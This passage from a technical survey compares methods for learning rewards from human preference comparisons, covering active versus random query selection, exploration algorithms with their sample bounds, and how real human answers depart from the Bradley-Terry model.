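A batch of two nearly identical questions, each with a score of 0.30 and with a similarity of 0.95, gets a batch score of 0.0008. Replacing one of them with a question that scores only 0.15 but has a similarity of 0.2 to the other raises the batch score to 0.0019, so the learner chooses the more varied pair. It builds larger batches one question at a time, always adding the one that raises the batch score the most.

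This method learned best of the batch methods in the paper's simulations, which included driving, tossing an object and landing a spacecraft. The theoretical support for it is much weaker. Finding the highest-scoring batch is NP-hard, and even the more accurate of the paper's two approximations only guarantees a score within a factor of eᵏ of the best possible for a batch of k questions, which is about 22,000 for ten questions. This guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the learned reward.

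### Recent tests against random questions

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and finding a way through a maze. The learner chose 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and simulated answers were wrong about 5 to 15% of the time. They compared it with four other ways of keeping a belief over a neural network, and ran each method with both random questions and questions chosen by mutual information. The score measured how well and how quickly the network learned to predict held-out answers:

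| Method | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

PreferenceEKF did at least as well as the alternatives and was much faster. With active selection it ran in 12 minutes, while the only method with similar accuracy, sampling the last layer's weights, took 780 minutes. But active selection improved its results by only about 0.01. It beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both used active selection, so PreferenceEKF with random questions was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. On these tasks, a better way of tracking the belief mattered more than a better way of choosing questions.

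The rule for choosing questions also mattered. Zhou and Biyik repeated the test with two other rules, one that picks the question on which the sampled networks disagree most and one that picks the question with the most uncertain answer. PreferenceEKF did no better with either rule than with random questions.

Jayasinghe and colleagues found a clearer advantage for active selection when ranking 5 to 25 items with simulated answers. They ran six selection rules 50 times in each of 100 settings, with 5 to 30 comparisons per item and five levels of noise. At low and moderate noise, asking about the pair with the most uncertain result worked best and clearly beat random selection.

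With two possible answers, this rule ranks questions in the same order as volume removal, so it also doesn't account for randomness in the person's answers. That does little harm when the person rarely errs, because there is little randomness to subtract. At the highest noise level, the rule did slightly worse than one based on the answer most likely to separate the items' estimated scores. With 10 items and 100 comparisons, the typical ranking had four of the 45 pairs in the wrong order under this rule and three under the other. The study did not include mutual information, which would have subtracted the randomness.

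The rule that simulated the answers to each question and picked the question that most reduced uncertainty about the ranking was the worst active rule at moderate noise. As in Ellis and colleagues' Reddit test, choosing each question for its immediate effect on the target quantity was not always the best way to learn that quantity.

The results for language models are mixed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to annotate. Two of its selection methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Such pairs are poor for measuring the exact size of the difference, but the goal here is to give the model clear examples of better and worse responses. The resulting datasets produced models as good as or better than those from static baselines, with as little as a sixth of the annotated data.

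Active selection also helped to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on 256,000 actively selected examples consistently outperformed one trained on the same number of randomly selected examples. The training data were labels for individual steps rather than comparisons, so the result is only indirect evidence about comparison queries.

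*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the online version studied, the current model generates several responses to each prompt, and a judge compares some of them. The study gave active and random selection the same number of comparisons, and tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters, with other models as judges. Models trained with active selection did not consistently win more comparisons against the starting model than those trained with random selection, and each round of training took about 20 times as long.

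Active selection did help in one unstable setting. When the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to give harmless answers, some runs with random selection collapsed. With two of the judges, average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 percentage points under random selection but stayed nearly unchanged under active selection. The effect was much smaller for two other models.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule. It picks the prompts with the least predictable responses, then the pairs of responses whose rewards, as implied by the model's own probabilities, differ most. Mutual information, by contrast, gives a pair a low score if every plausible reward predicts the same clear winner. Their result is therefore strong evidence against that rule in that setting, but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

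### When random questions do nearly as well

Active selection can greatly reduce the number of questions needed when answers contain no noise, as in the earlier example with 25 items and two features. When answers are noisy, the learner has to average over them, so the reduction is often much smaller.

How much a learner gains by choosing its questions depends on the pool it chooses from. Suppose the reward has one unknown weight with a true value of 1, and each question has a feature difference x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's information about the weight is x²p(1 − p), which is highest when x is about 2.4 or −2.4. If the pool contains values of x spread evenly from −5 to 5, a learner that picks at random needs about 1.6 times as many answers as one that always asks the best question. If the pool runs from −20 to 20, the random learner needs about 5.3 times as many, because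 most of the questions have obvious answers.

Oh and colleagues explain their result similarly. The current model generates all the candidate responses, so they are already relevant to what it needs to learn, and a random pair is a good question. Oh and colleagues add that models with strong pretraining need little steering. Two of Wilson and colleagues' much older tasks showed the same pattern.

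Active selection also depends on how well the belief represents uncertainty about the reward. Zhou and Biyik tested dropout, which approximates a belief by switching off random parts of the network. It represented the uncertainty poorly, and using it to choose questions brought no benefit. Disagreement among Christiano and colleagues' three networks was also an unreliable guide to which questions to ask.

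A more accurate learned reward may not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards learned by each method, the policies all reached similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. The methods had differed clearly in how well they predicted answers, but those differences had little effect on which actions looked best.

The simulated answers in these control tasks came from a single consistent reward. Zhou and Biyik also ran the 12 tasks with answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a belief about one person's reward can't represent.

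## Asking questions while exploring an unknown environment

Most of the counts so far assume that the learner can show the person any pair of trajectories. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't do this, because it has to act to produce each trajectory and doesn't know in advance where its actions lead. It therefore needs both episodes, which are complete runs in the environment, and answers from the person. A method can often reduce the number of one by using more of the other.

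### Informative pairs can be hard to reach

Suppose a robot has to compare two actions at the end of a corridor with 10 doors, and each door opens for only one of the robot's five actions. A robot that acts at random gets through all the doors about once in 5^10 (about 9.8 million) episodes. If it records which action opened each door, it can soon reach the end every time.

Some states are hard to reach however well the robot plans, because outcomes are random. Suppose even the best route reaches one of these states in only one episode in 1,000. Measuring a small gap between two actions there to a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 400 answers. Each answer needs two visits to the state, so the robot would need about 800,000 episodes.

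Skipping those questions might reduce the average reward very little. If the wrong action in that state loses at most 1 unit of reward, the average loss is at most 0.001 per episode. Only a learner that has to find every reward needs to ask those questions.

### Finding good actions without a reward model

Xu and colleagues count steps and comparisons separately. Their methods find the best action in each state without estimating a reward. They use a dueling bandit algorithm, which picks the best of several options by repeatedly comparing two of them.

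The method PPS uses a simulator that can start from any state, and works backwards from the last step. At each state, it tries two actions, follows each with the best policy found so far for the later steps, and asks the person to compare the results. The choice at each state must be accurate to about ε/H, because errors can add up over H steps. PPS needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can always succeed with fewer than order SA/ε², so PPS is within a factor of H² of the best possible.

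Without a simulator, the learner has to find its own way to each state. A second method, PEPS, handles this as follows:

1. It picks a target state, again working backwards from the last step.
2. It gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for everything else, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there.
3. When it arrives, it takes one of the two actions under comparison and then follows the best policy found so far.
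4. On its next arrival, it takes the other action, and the person compares the two runs from the target onwards.

PEPS needs no more comparisons than PPS, but it takes on the order of H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε steps. A variant spends the same number of episodes on every target, so it learns less about states that are hard to reach. The variant reduces the first term to H²S²A/ε² but raises the number of comparisons to HS²A/ε².

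The variant saves few steps unless ε is very small. Take five steps with 10 states each, so that S = 50 in Xu and colleagues' notation, with five actions and ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give:

| Version | Comparisons | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer comparisons | 625,000 | 40.6 billion |
| Fewer steps | 6,250,000 | 39.1 billion |

The variant takes ten times as many comparisons to save 4% of the steps. The S⁴ term, which both versions share, dominates until ε falls below about 1/S.

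The formulas are also far too pessimistic for small problems. In tests on a 4 × 4 grid and on random MDPs with 20 states, PEPS used only two to eight episodes per non-terminal state and still outperformed two earlier methods. On the grid, it almost always found the optimal policy when the simulated answers were nearly noiseless.

### Exploring first and asking afterwards

PEPS keeps a person waiting while it travels back to the target state. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by finishing all the exploration before the first question. Their method, REGIME, assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of d known features:

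1. It explores without any reward until it has an accurate model of the transitions.
2. Using the model, it looks for the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. It adds this pair to a list and repeats the search.
3. It runs each pair of policies once and stores the two trajectories.
4. The person compares all the stored pairs, and several people can share the work.
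5. It fits the weights by maximum likelihood and computes the best policy for the resulting reward.

This is offline querying, but the learner still designs its questions carefully. It can also reuse the trajectories to learn another person's reward if the features stay the same.

The number of answers is of order κ²d²/ε², ignoring powers of H, where κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)) and p is the probability that the person prefers the first trajectory. The size of the environment doesn't appear in this formula because learning the transitions takes episodes but no answers. The number of trajectory pairs is of order (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε².

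According to Zhan and colleagues, an earlier method that asks a question after every pair of runs needs the second number of answers as well. With 100 states, 5 actions and 5 features, the two formulas give these multiples of 1/ε²:

| Largest gap in return | Answers if exploration comes first | Answers if every pair of runs gets one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 251,000 | 390 |
| 3 | 12,000 | 262,000 | 21 |
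| 5 | 566,000 | 816,000 | 1.4 |

Exploring first saves a great deal when the environment is large and returns are similar. As the gaps in return grow, κ² dominates both counts and the saving disappears. (The paper prints exp(2r_max) in its formula for κ, where r_max is the largest possible return. Its own definition gives exp(r_max), which the table uses.)

A learner that chooses all its pairs in advance can't avoid lopsided ones, because it doesn't yet know which runs are good. To reduce κ, Zhan and colleagues propose showing the person one state and two actions, and asking which action would be better if the robot behaved optimally from then on. In a 10-step task with a return of up to 10, a single mistake might lower the return by at most 1. The largest gap would then be 1 instead of 10, and κ would fall from about 22,000 to 5. However, the person has to know what optimal behaviour would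 look like.

### Asking after every round

The earlier method comes from Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*. In each round, it does the following:

1. It fits the weights to all the answers so far.
2. It keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the uncertainty in the weights.
3. From these, it picks the two policies whose difference in expected features is most uncertain.
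4. It runs both policies once and asks which run was better.

The goal in dueling reinforcement learning is low cumulative regret, which is the return lost over all T rounds, averaged over the two policies run in each round. REGIME may run two very poor policies if comparing them is informative. In dueling reinforcement learning, running them would add to the regret, and the algorithm stops using policies once it has ruled them out.

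When the transitions are known, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order κd√T. This bound doesn't depend on S or A, although their abstract prints an extra factor of SH. With unknown transitions, the regret is at most of order

(√d + H² + S)√(dT) + √(SAHT).

Because the regret grows with √T, halving the average loss per round takes four times as many rounds. The bound implies that about (d² + dS² + dH⁴ + SAH)/ε² rounds are enough for an average loss of ε. Its main term in S is S²d, but Zhan and colleagues used S²Ad, from an earlier version, in their comparison. With the newer bound, the ratio of 390 in the table would be about 78.

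Neither method is practical as stated, because both have to search over all policies. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, there are 5^100 deterministic policies. Pacchiano and colleagues also allow features of a whole trajectory that aren't sums over its steps, so the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far, and there are even more policies to search.

The factor κ may increase regret less than these bounds suggest. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies the one-step case. Its algorithm, GINOP, compares the two options that maximize the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty in the gap between them. As it learns, it increasingly compares good options with each other, so the two possible answers become almost equally likely and each comparison is informative. The main term of the regret bound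 then depends not on κ but on the value of 1/(p(1 − p)) near the best option, which is about 4.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. This holds in the long run, but their bound has a second term, proportional to κ, that is larger in the early rounds. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000. If all the other factors were 1, the √T term would overtake the second term only after about 480 million rounds.

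### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A learner that runs for a long time doesn't need an answer in every round. Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, add a test that decides whether a question is worth asking. They assume that the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features. In each round, their algorithm works as follows:

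1. It fits the reward weights to the answers so far and adds random noise, with more noise in directions that are still uncertain.
2. It estimates the value of future states from the observed transitions and adds noise to that too.
3. It computes the best policy for these noisy estimates by ordinary dynamic programming, which takes polynomial time.
4. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
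5. It draws pairs of plausible rewards and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the gap between the two runs. It asks the person only if the disagreement exceeds a threshold.

The noise makes the agent try policies that might be good, so the algorithm never has to search through all policies. Comparing the new policy with the previous one is also more practical than comparing two runs of the same policy, because those runs become nearly identical as the policy settles and leave little to compare.

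If the threshold is T^(−β) for some β up to 1/2, the regret grows as T^(1−β) and the number of answers as T^(2β), ignoring other factors. For a million rounds, this gives:

| β | Average loss per round | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In every row, the number of answers is one divided by the square of the average loss, so the agent can run for ten times as many rounds at the same average loss without asking more questions.

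This trade-off can't be improved. Ayush Sekhari and co-workers proved that any algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^(1−β) must ask on the order of T^(2β) questions in some problems. They proved this for one-step problems, a special case of MDPs.

The dependence on the number of features is much worse. Wu and Sun's bounds imply that reaching an average loss of ε takes about d⁵γ⁴/ε² answers, where γ grows with κ. With one feature for each state-action pair, the d⁵ factor becomes S⁵A⁵. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the factors in d and H may be loose.

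### Testing two plausible versions of the world

If the agent's performance during training doesn't matter, the learner can concentrate entirely on finding a good final policy. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, do this with an algorithm called PSPL. It starts with comparisons that someone has already collected and uses them to form a belief about the reward and the transitions. In each round, it then does the following:

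1. It draws two complete versions of the world from the belief, each with its own reward and transitions.
2. It computes the best policy for each version.
3. It runs both policies once and asks the person which run was better.
4. It updates the belief with the answer and the observed transitions.

At the end, the method returns the best policy for the most probable version. If the two sampled versions lead to the same behaviour, the remaining uncertainty probably matters little for the choice of policy; otherwise, the comparison tests a difference that could change that choice.

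The belief also accounts for the rater's competence. One parameter describes how consistently the rater follows their own idea of the reward, and the other describes how close that idea is to the true reward. In simulations, raters who scored higher on either measure led to better policies.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the final policy, averaged over the starting belief, is at most of order √(S²AH³/K) after K rounds. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes about S²AH³/ε² rounds, with one answer per round.

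They also claim that the loss shrinks exponentially with the number N of earlier comparisons, which can't be true in general. Suppose there are 10,000 states and 5 actions, and a rater who errs 10% of the time has compared 1,000 pairs of 10-step runs. The formula then gives a loss of practically zero. But those runs contain at most 20,000 state-action pairs, so the learner hasn't observed what happens after at least 30,000 of the 50,000 possible pairs.

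PSPL needs an exact belief, which is hard to compute, so the experiments used an approximation that refits the model to random subsets of the data and treats each fit as a draw from the belief. On two standard control problems, this version of PSPL did better than dueling reinforcement learning and an earlier method based on posterior sampling. However, dueling reinforcement learning started without the earlier comparisons, which may explain part of the difference.

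### Turning answers into rewards for an ordinary algorithm

All these methods have exploration procedures designed for preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, show that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm is often enough. Their interface, P2R, sits between the algorithm and the person and supplies the rewards that the algorithm would normally observe:

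1. It runs a random policy once and keeps the result, τ₀, as a permanent reference.
2. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all the plausible reward functions nearly agree on the gap between τ and τ₀.
3. If they do, it returns that gap without asking anyone.
4. If they don't, it asks the person to compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of wins into a gap, and removes reward functions that don't fit.

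The algorithm needs as many episodes as it would with real rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in the rewards. The number of answers it needs depends on how complex the reward is, not on how long the algorithm runs. For an MDP without features, Wang and colleagues obtain about H³SA/ε² episodes and κ²H²S²A²/ε² answers, assuming that the person can compare single state-action pairs.

P2R compares every trajectory with τ₀, so its comparisons form a star. Because τ₀ comes from a random policy, which usually performs poorly, good trajectories will beat τ₀ almost every time. Unlike SE-POPO, P2R never switches to a stronger baseline.

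The reduction also fails if the learner doesn't know how answers depend on gaps in return. Suppose the person prefers x to 0 in 65% of comparisons, 1 to x in 60%, and 1 to 0 in 74%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, x lies about 60% of the way from 0 to 1. Another increasing function from gaps to probabilities fits the same three percentages with x at 0.8. A gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise is better than x in the first case and worse in the second. More answers would only confirm the same percentages. The reduction fails for noise-free answers too.

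### Comparing the counts

The table gives the main terms in each bound, without constants or logarithmic factors. For the two methods that bound regret, ε is the average loss per round.

| Method | Setting and main assumptions | Episodes or pairs of episodes | Answers | What ε limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, fewer answers | No features; better policies win more often | S²AH²/ε³ + S⁴AH²/ε | SAH²/ε² | Loss of the final policy |
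| Xu and colleagues, fewer steps | As above | S²AH/ε² + S⁴AH²/ε | S²AH/ε² | Loss of the final policy |
| Zhan and colleagues | d reward features; Bradley-Terry answers | (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε², without powers of H | κ²d²/ε², without powers of H | Loss of the final policy |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | d trajectory features; Bradley-Terry answers | (d² + dS² + dH⁴ + SAH)/ε² | The same | Average loss while learning |
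| Wu and Sun | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | d⁶H⁵γ²/ε² | d⁵γ⁴/ε² | Average loss while learning |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Correct starting belief; known rater competence | S²AH³/ε² | The same | Final loss, averaged over the belief |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparisons of single state-action pairs | H³SA/ε² | κ²H²S²A²/ε² | Loss of the final policy |

The rows can't be ranked by their formulas alone. Xu and colleagues count the states at all steps together, so their S corresponds to HS in Drago and colleagues' notation. They also scale rewards so that no policy's value exceeds 1, whereas several of the other papers allow returns of up to H. For a 10-step task, an error of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of the range in Xu and colleagues' row but a hundredth of the range in the rows for those papers.

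A bound on regret also limits the expected loss of the final policy, because a learner can pick at random one of the policies it ran and expect to lose no more than the average. The reverse isn't true, since a learner that explores for 10,000 episodes and loses 0.5 in each has a regret of 5,000 even if it ends with a perfect policy.

None of the bounds limits the distance between the learned reward and the true one, which Drago and colleagues want to control. The clearest example is Xu and colleagues' method, which produces no reward at all. The number of answers it needs can grow in proportion to SA, compared with S²A² for Wang and colleagues' method, but the learner would have to ask again if the environment changed.

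### When one judgement covers the whole run

A comparison of two complete runs doesn't show which steps made one better than the other. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much more data a learner needs without this information. Their learner has a fixed set of runs, each with a single noisy score for its total return. If the runs cover the best policy's actions well, the learner needs about H⁴/ε² runs, and no method can do better in general. Replacing a reward at every step with one score per run multiplies the number of runs needed by H.

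A simple case shows how H⁴ can arise. Suppose each of the H steps has two actions, and the better one earns Δ more. If the total score can be wrong by as much as H, finding the better action at one step takes about H²/Δ² runs, and the same runs can be used for all the steps. A learner that gets every step wrong loses HΔ, so a total loss of ε corresponds to Δ = ε/H, which makes the number of runs about H⁴/ε². The transitions in this case are completely known, so none of these runs are needed for exploration.

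Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on H for Bradley-Terry comparisons, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. Like κ, these constants can be very large.

Learning from one comparison per pair of runs is also possible when states and actions are continuous. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly, as measured by a known kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two state-action pairs. Their algorithm fits the reward to the comparisons and uses random noise to explore, much as Wu and Sun's does. After K answers, its regret is at most of order

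K^(1 − (b − 1)²/(2b(b + 1))),

where b is larger for smoother functions. Pavlovic and colleagues describe it as the first computationally efficient algorithm in this setting whose average loss provably approaches zero.

However, the guaranteed rate can be extremely slow. With b = 2, the regret grows as K^0.92, and reducing the average loss to 0.1 would take about 10^12 answers if all the constants were 1. With b = 5, the same calculation gives about 5,600 answers.

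All these polynomial rates assume that the total return is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also study tasks in which a run succeeds only if every step does. Suppose each step has one right action and one wrong one, and the learner sees only whether the whole run succeeded. A random run succeeds with probability 2^(−H), and the learner can't tell how many mistakes a failed run contained. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed set of runs may need on the order of 2^H runs, even when it knows the transitions and the data cover every action well.

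For 20 steps, that is about a million runs. Comparing whole runs doesn't help because any two failures tie, so an active learner still has to try one combination after another. If the person could judge each step separately, 20 noise-free comparisons would be enough.

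## How people's answers depart from the assumed model

Most of the query counts so far assume that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. That model allows for random mistakes, which the learner can average out by asking again. Some departures from the model only add noise, so the learner needs more answers, but others add bias, which more answers can't remove.

### Near-ties are informative in theory and hard in practice

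Under the Bradley-Terry model, near-ties are the best questions for measuring a gap in reward, so the index criterion favours them. But people find near-ties difficult and take longer to answer them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

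Near-ties take longer to answer, but they can still save time overall because they require fewer answers. At the largest difference, Xing's fitted curve implies that people pick the better bar 97% of the time. Measuring that difference to a standard deviation of 0.1 would take about 3,300 answers, or 76 minutes. A tie would take 400 answers, or 15 minutes.

A more serious problem is that people may not notice a small difference. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, give the example of a self-driving car that asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Suppose nine items are spaced 0.15 apart in reward, and a person tosses a coin whenever two items differ by less than 0.2. Answers about neighbouring items then split evenly, so a chain of comparisons between neighbours gives all nine items the same reward, however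 many answers the learner collects. If the learner compared the best item with the worst, which are 1.2 apart, the person would pick the better one 77% of the time. The threshold biases the estimated difference between each pair of neighbours, and the bias accumulates along the chain.

### Questions designed to be easy

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proposed choosing questions by mutual information, which favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. The 2021 paper compared this rule with volume removal in a user study. Fifteen people took part in simulations of driving and of tossing an object, and 12 worked with a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

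Participants rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

This result is less surprising given that the baseline, volume removal, can favour questions whose answers provide no information. Avoiding such questions helped, but the study didn't test near-ties chosen to measure a gap precisely.

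There is also a case against easy questions. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), their answers say little about the strength of a preference. How much an easy question is worth depends on what the learner already knows:

| Two equally likely values of the gap | Information in one answer |
|---|---|
| −3 or 3 | 0.72 bits |
| −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.044 bits |
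| 3 or 4 | 0.005 bits |

The first question is easy, and it is informative because the learner doesn't yet know which option is better. The last is just as easy but provides very little information, because the learner is unsure only how much better one option is. Easy questions therefore suit the early stages of learning, but a learner that has to estimate every reward precisely will eventually need harder ones.

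Offering "about equal" as a third answer makes near-ties easier to answer. In the version Bıyık and colleagues tested, a person facing an exact tie gives this answer 46% of the time. Under their model, each answer to such a question carries about 15% more information about the gap than a forced choice. In their simulations, the option also reduced the number of wrong answers. They also let the learner subtract a penalty from each question's score, such as one for the time the person needs to answer, and stop when every question's penalty exceeds its score.

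### Response times as evidence of strength

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a learner can use a stopwatch to get more from easy questions. The response-time paper uses a diffusion model from psychology. Evidence for one option over the other builds up at a rate u, proportional to the difference in value, with random fluctuations. The person decides when the total reaches a barrier at a or −a. This model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry, with a gap of 2au, and it also predicts the average decision time:

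average time = (a/u) × tanh(au), or a² for a tie.

If the learner records each choice as 1 or −1, the average choice is tanh(au). Dividing this by the average time gives u/a, which measures the strength of the preference. With a = 1, the paper's large-sample results imply these numbers of answers for a standard deviation of 0.1 in the gap:

| True gap | Chance that the better one wins | Decision time relative to a tie | Answers, choices only | Answers, choices and times (at most) |
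|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 | 510 | 430 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 | 2,200 | 660 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 | 15,000 | 1,000 |

With response times, the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. If people followed this model, wide gaps would no longer be a serious obstacle, and a high index would matter much less.

In simulations based on three datasets of real choices, adding response times made the learner less likely to pick the wrong option as the best. Xing's reanalysis also found a weak but useful signal in response times. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference between the bars, compared with 0.0001 bits for a single choice.

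The method assumes that the time a person spends taking in the question is constant and known, though in the simulations a learner that wasn't given this time did nearly as well. Occasional distractions add noise. If some clips take longer to watch, the learner's estimates will be biased, because it treats the extra time as a sign of a weak preference.

### Attention-limited answers and the cycle test

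An even split of answers doesn't always mean that two options are equally good. A person may have missed a large but subtle difference, such as a serious error in a fluent piece of writing. Xing models this by separating the reward a person would assign after full consideration from what a quick answer reveals:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = η + β × (considered gap).

The left side is the log-odds of the choice, which the Bradley-Terry model equates with the gap itself. The multiplier β measures how strongly the answer depends on the considered gap, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats.

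If β is the same for every pair and there is no default, the answers only shrink or stretch the learned reward, so the best policy stays the same. Low attention then acts like noise, and the learner needs on the order of 1/(β²δ²) answers to find the sign of a gap δ. For a gap of 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, Xing's bound gives a minimum of 4 answers when β = 1 and 325 when β = 0.1.

Uneven attention causes bias. Take three items with considered rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Xing uses them to show how a Bradley-Terry fit can reverse a ranking. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

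| Comparison | Considered gap | β | Log-odds | Chance that the better item wins | Chance in the Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In each pair, people choose the better item more often than not. But if the learner queries the three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards approach 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly ranks B above A. B's lopsided wins over C raise its score by more than its narrow losses to A lower it.

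The cycle test detects this kind of inconsistency by adding up the log-odds around a loop. The log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. Xing proves that some reward exactly reproduces all the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

A query basis contains no loops, so a learner that uses one can't run the test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every basis leads to the same rewards. In this example, each basis gives a different ranking, even with unlimited answers:

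| Query basis | Index V | Learned rewards for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.105 | 2.4, 2.0, 0 |
| A–C and B–C | 0.105 | 0.4, 2.0, 0 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.240 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

The index criterion selects the last basis, which gives B and C the same reward, because it treats weak attention as a near-tie. By Xing's formula, an answer's information about the considered gap is β²p(1 − p), not p(1 − p). This is 0.42 for B against C, and 0.04 and 0.01 for the other two pairs, so the index criterion leaves out the most informative question.

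Passing the test doesn't prove that the reward is right. If people favour confident-sounding answers by a fixed amount, the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop, and the learned reward includes the bias. Xing also proves that the choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, because for any reward, some set of defaults reproduces the answers exactly.

Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the person didn't notice. In the diffusion model, this works if the person missed the difference through haste. A careful person facing a tiny difference and a hasty one facing a difference ten times as large can both choose the better option 55% of the time, but the hasty person decides 100 times faster. Response times don't help if the person looks carefully and still can't see the difference, because evidence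 then builds up as slowly as for a real near-tie, and both the choices and the times look the same.

Xing applied the cycle test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Inconsistency around cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). No single set of scores therefore fits the votes exactly, but after a correction for chance, the best set loses only about 0.0013 bits per comparison.

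The votes came from many people and many prompts, which can produce loops even if each person is consistent. Counting ties as half a win for each side, instead of excluding them, raised the p-value to 0.06. The data are consistent with uneven attention but don't show that it was the cause.

### Pairs that people cannot compare

An even split can also come from conflicting aims, as when one route is much faster and another much safer. Methods usually discard such cases or treat them as ties. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) instead allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. They cite psychological experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted, and a 2022 study in which people who could defer chose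 more consistently than people who had to choose.

Their model gives each trajectory a separate return for each aim. With two aims and gaps g₁ and g₂, the two preferences get scores of (g₁ + g₂)/2 and −(g₁ + g₂)/2. "Equally good" gets a constant score, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the difference between g₁ and g₂. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With a constant of 1 and an incomparability score of 0.4 × |g₁ − g₂|, the probabilities are:

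| Gap in speed, gap in safety | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 84% | 0.2% | 11% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 5, −5 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 92% |
| 5, −3 | 9% | 1% | 9% | 81% |

If a learner keeps only the clear preferences, those answers follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model for the sum of the two gaps. In the last row, for example, the first option wins 88% of the clear preferences, as the model predicts for a gap of 2. Under this model, discarding the other answers doesn't bias the summed reward, but it wastes about nine questions in ten. Counting them as ties would bias the estimate by making the gap of 2 look like a gap of 0.16.

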